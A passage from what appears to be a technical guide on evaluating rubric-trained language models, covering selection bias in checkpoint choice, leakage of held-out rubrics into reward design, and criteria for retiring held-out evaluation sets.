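| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The overestimate is smaller if one checkpoint really is much better than the others, because it will usually be selected regardless of luck. If luck raises the selected checkpoint's held-out score but not its training-rubric score, selection also makes the gap look smaller by the same amount as the overestimate, which can hide real targeting.

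Reporting only the best of several results also raises the reported score. *ConRub-Med* reports an average of 39.0 on HealthBench Hard, with a range of 37.9 to 40.0, so reporting only the highest score would have added a point.

Grading the winner's answers again doesn't remove the bias, because the prompts that happened to suit it are still in the set. The team needs to grade the winner on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

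### Revising the reward, and when to retire the set

If a team has used the held-out rubric to revise the reward, it needs new held-out criteria, preferably from new authors, as well as new prompts. Suppose held-out grading shows that a policy puts urgent advice too late in its answers, and the team adds "puts urgent advice first" to the training rubric. The next policy scores higher on the held-out rubric. Its answers may be better, but that part of the held-out rubric now measures something the policy was trained to do, even on new prompts.

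A team can leak information from the held-out rubric into the reward without copying a criterion. If it tries ten reward designs and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, it has used the held-out rubric to choose the reward. Li and colleagues used HealthBench scores this way when they decided to leave negative criteria out of RubricHub, so HealthBench is a less independent test of policies trained on RubricHub.

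The simplest precaution is to divide the held-out material before training. The team uses one part to choose checkpoints and revise the reward, and keeps the other sealed until it has settled on a final policy. Different people should write the criteria for the two parts. The team should also record each time it looks at a score and how many policies it compared.

No fixed number of uses makes a set worthless, but a team should stop reporting its scores as held-out results in any of these cases:

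- Someone has changed the training rubric, judge instructions or aggregation rule because of results on the set.
- The likely overestimate from selection is as large as the improvement the team wants to report.
- The prompts or criteria have turned up in training data, or have been public long enough that nobody can rule this out.
- The policy gains clearly more on the working set than on the sealed one, and the sealed set isn't simply harder to improve on.
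- The policy meets nearly all the criteria, which leaves no room to measure further improvement.

A retired set can still serve as a working set or as training material. The sealed set can also become a working set after a single use. If the final policy scores badly on it and the team revises the reward in response, the team needs a new sealed set for the next policy.
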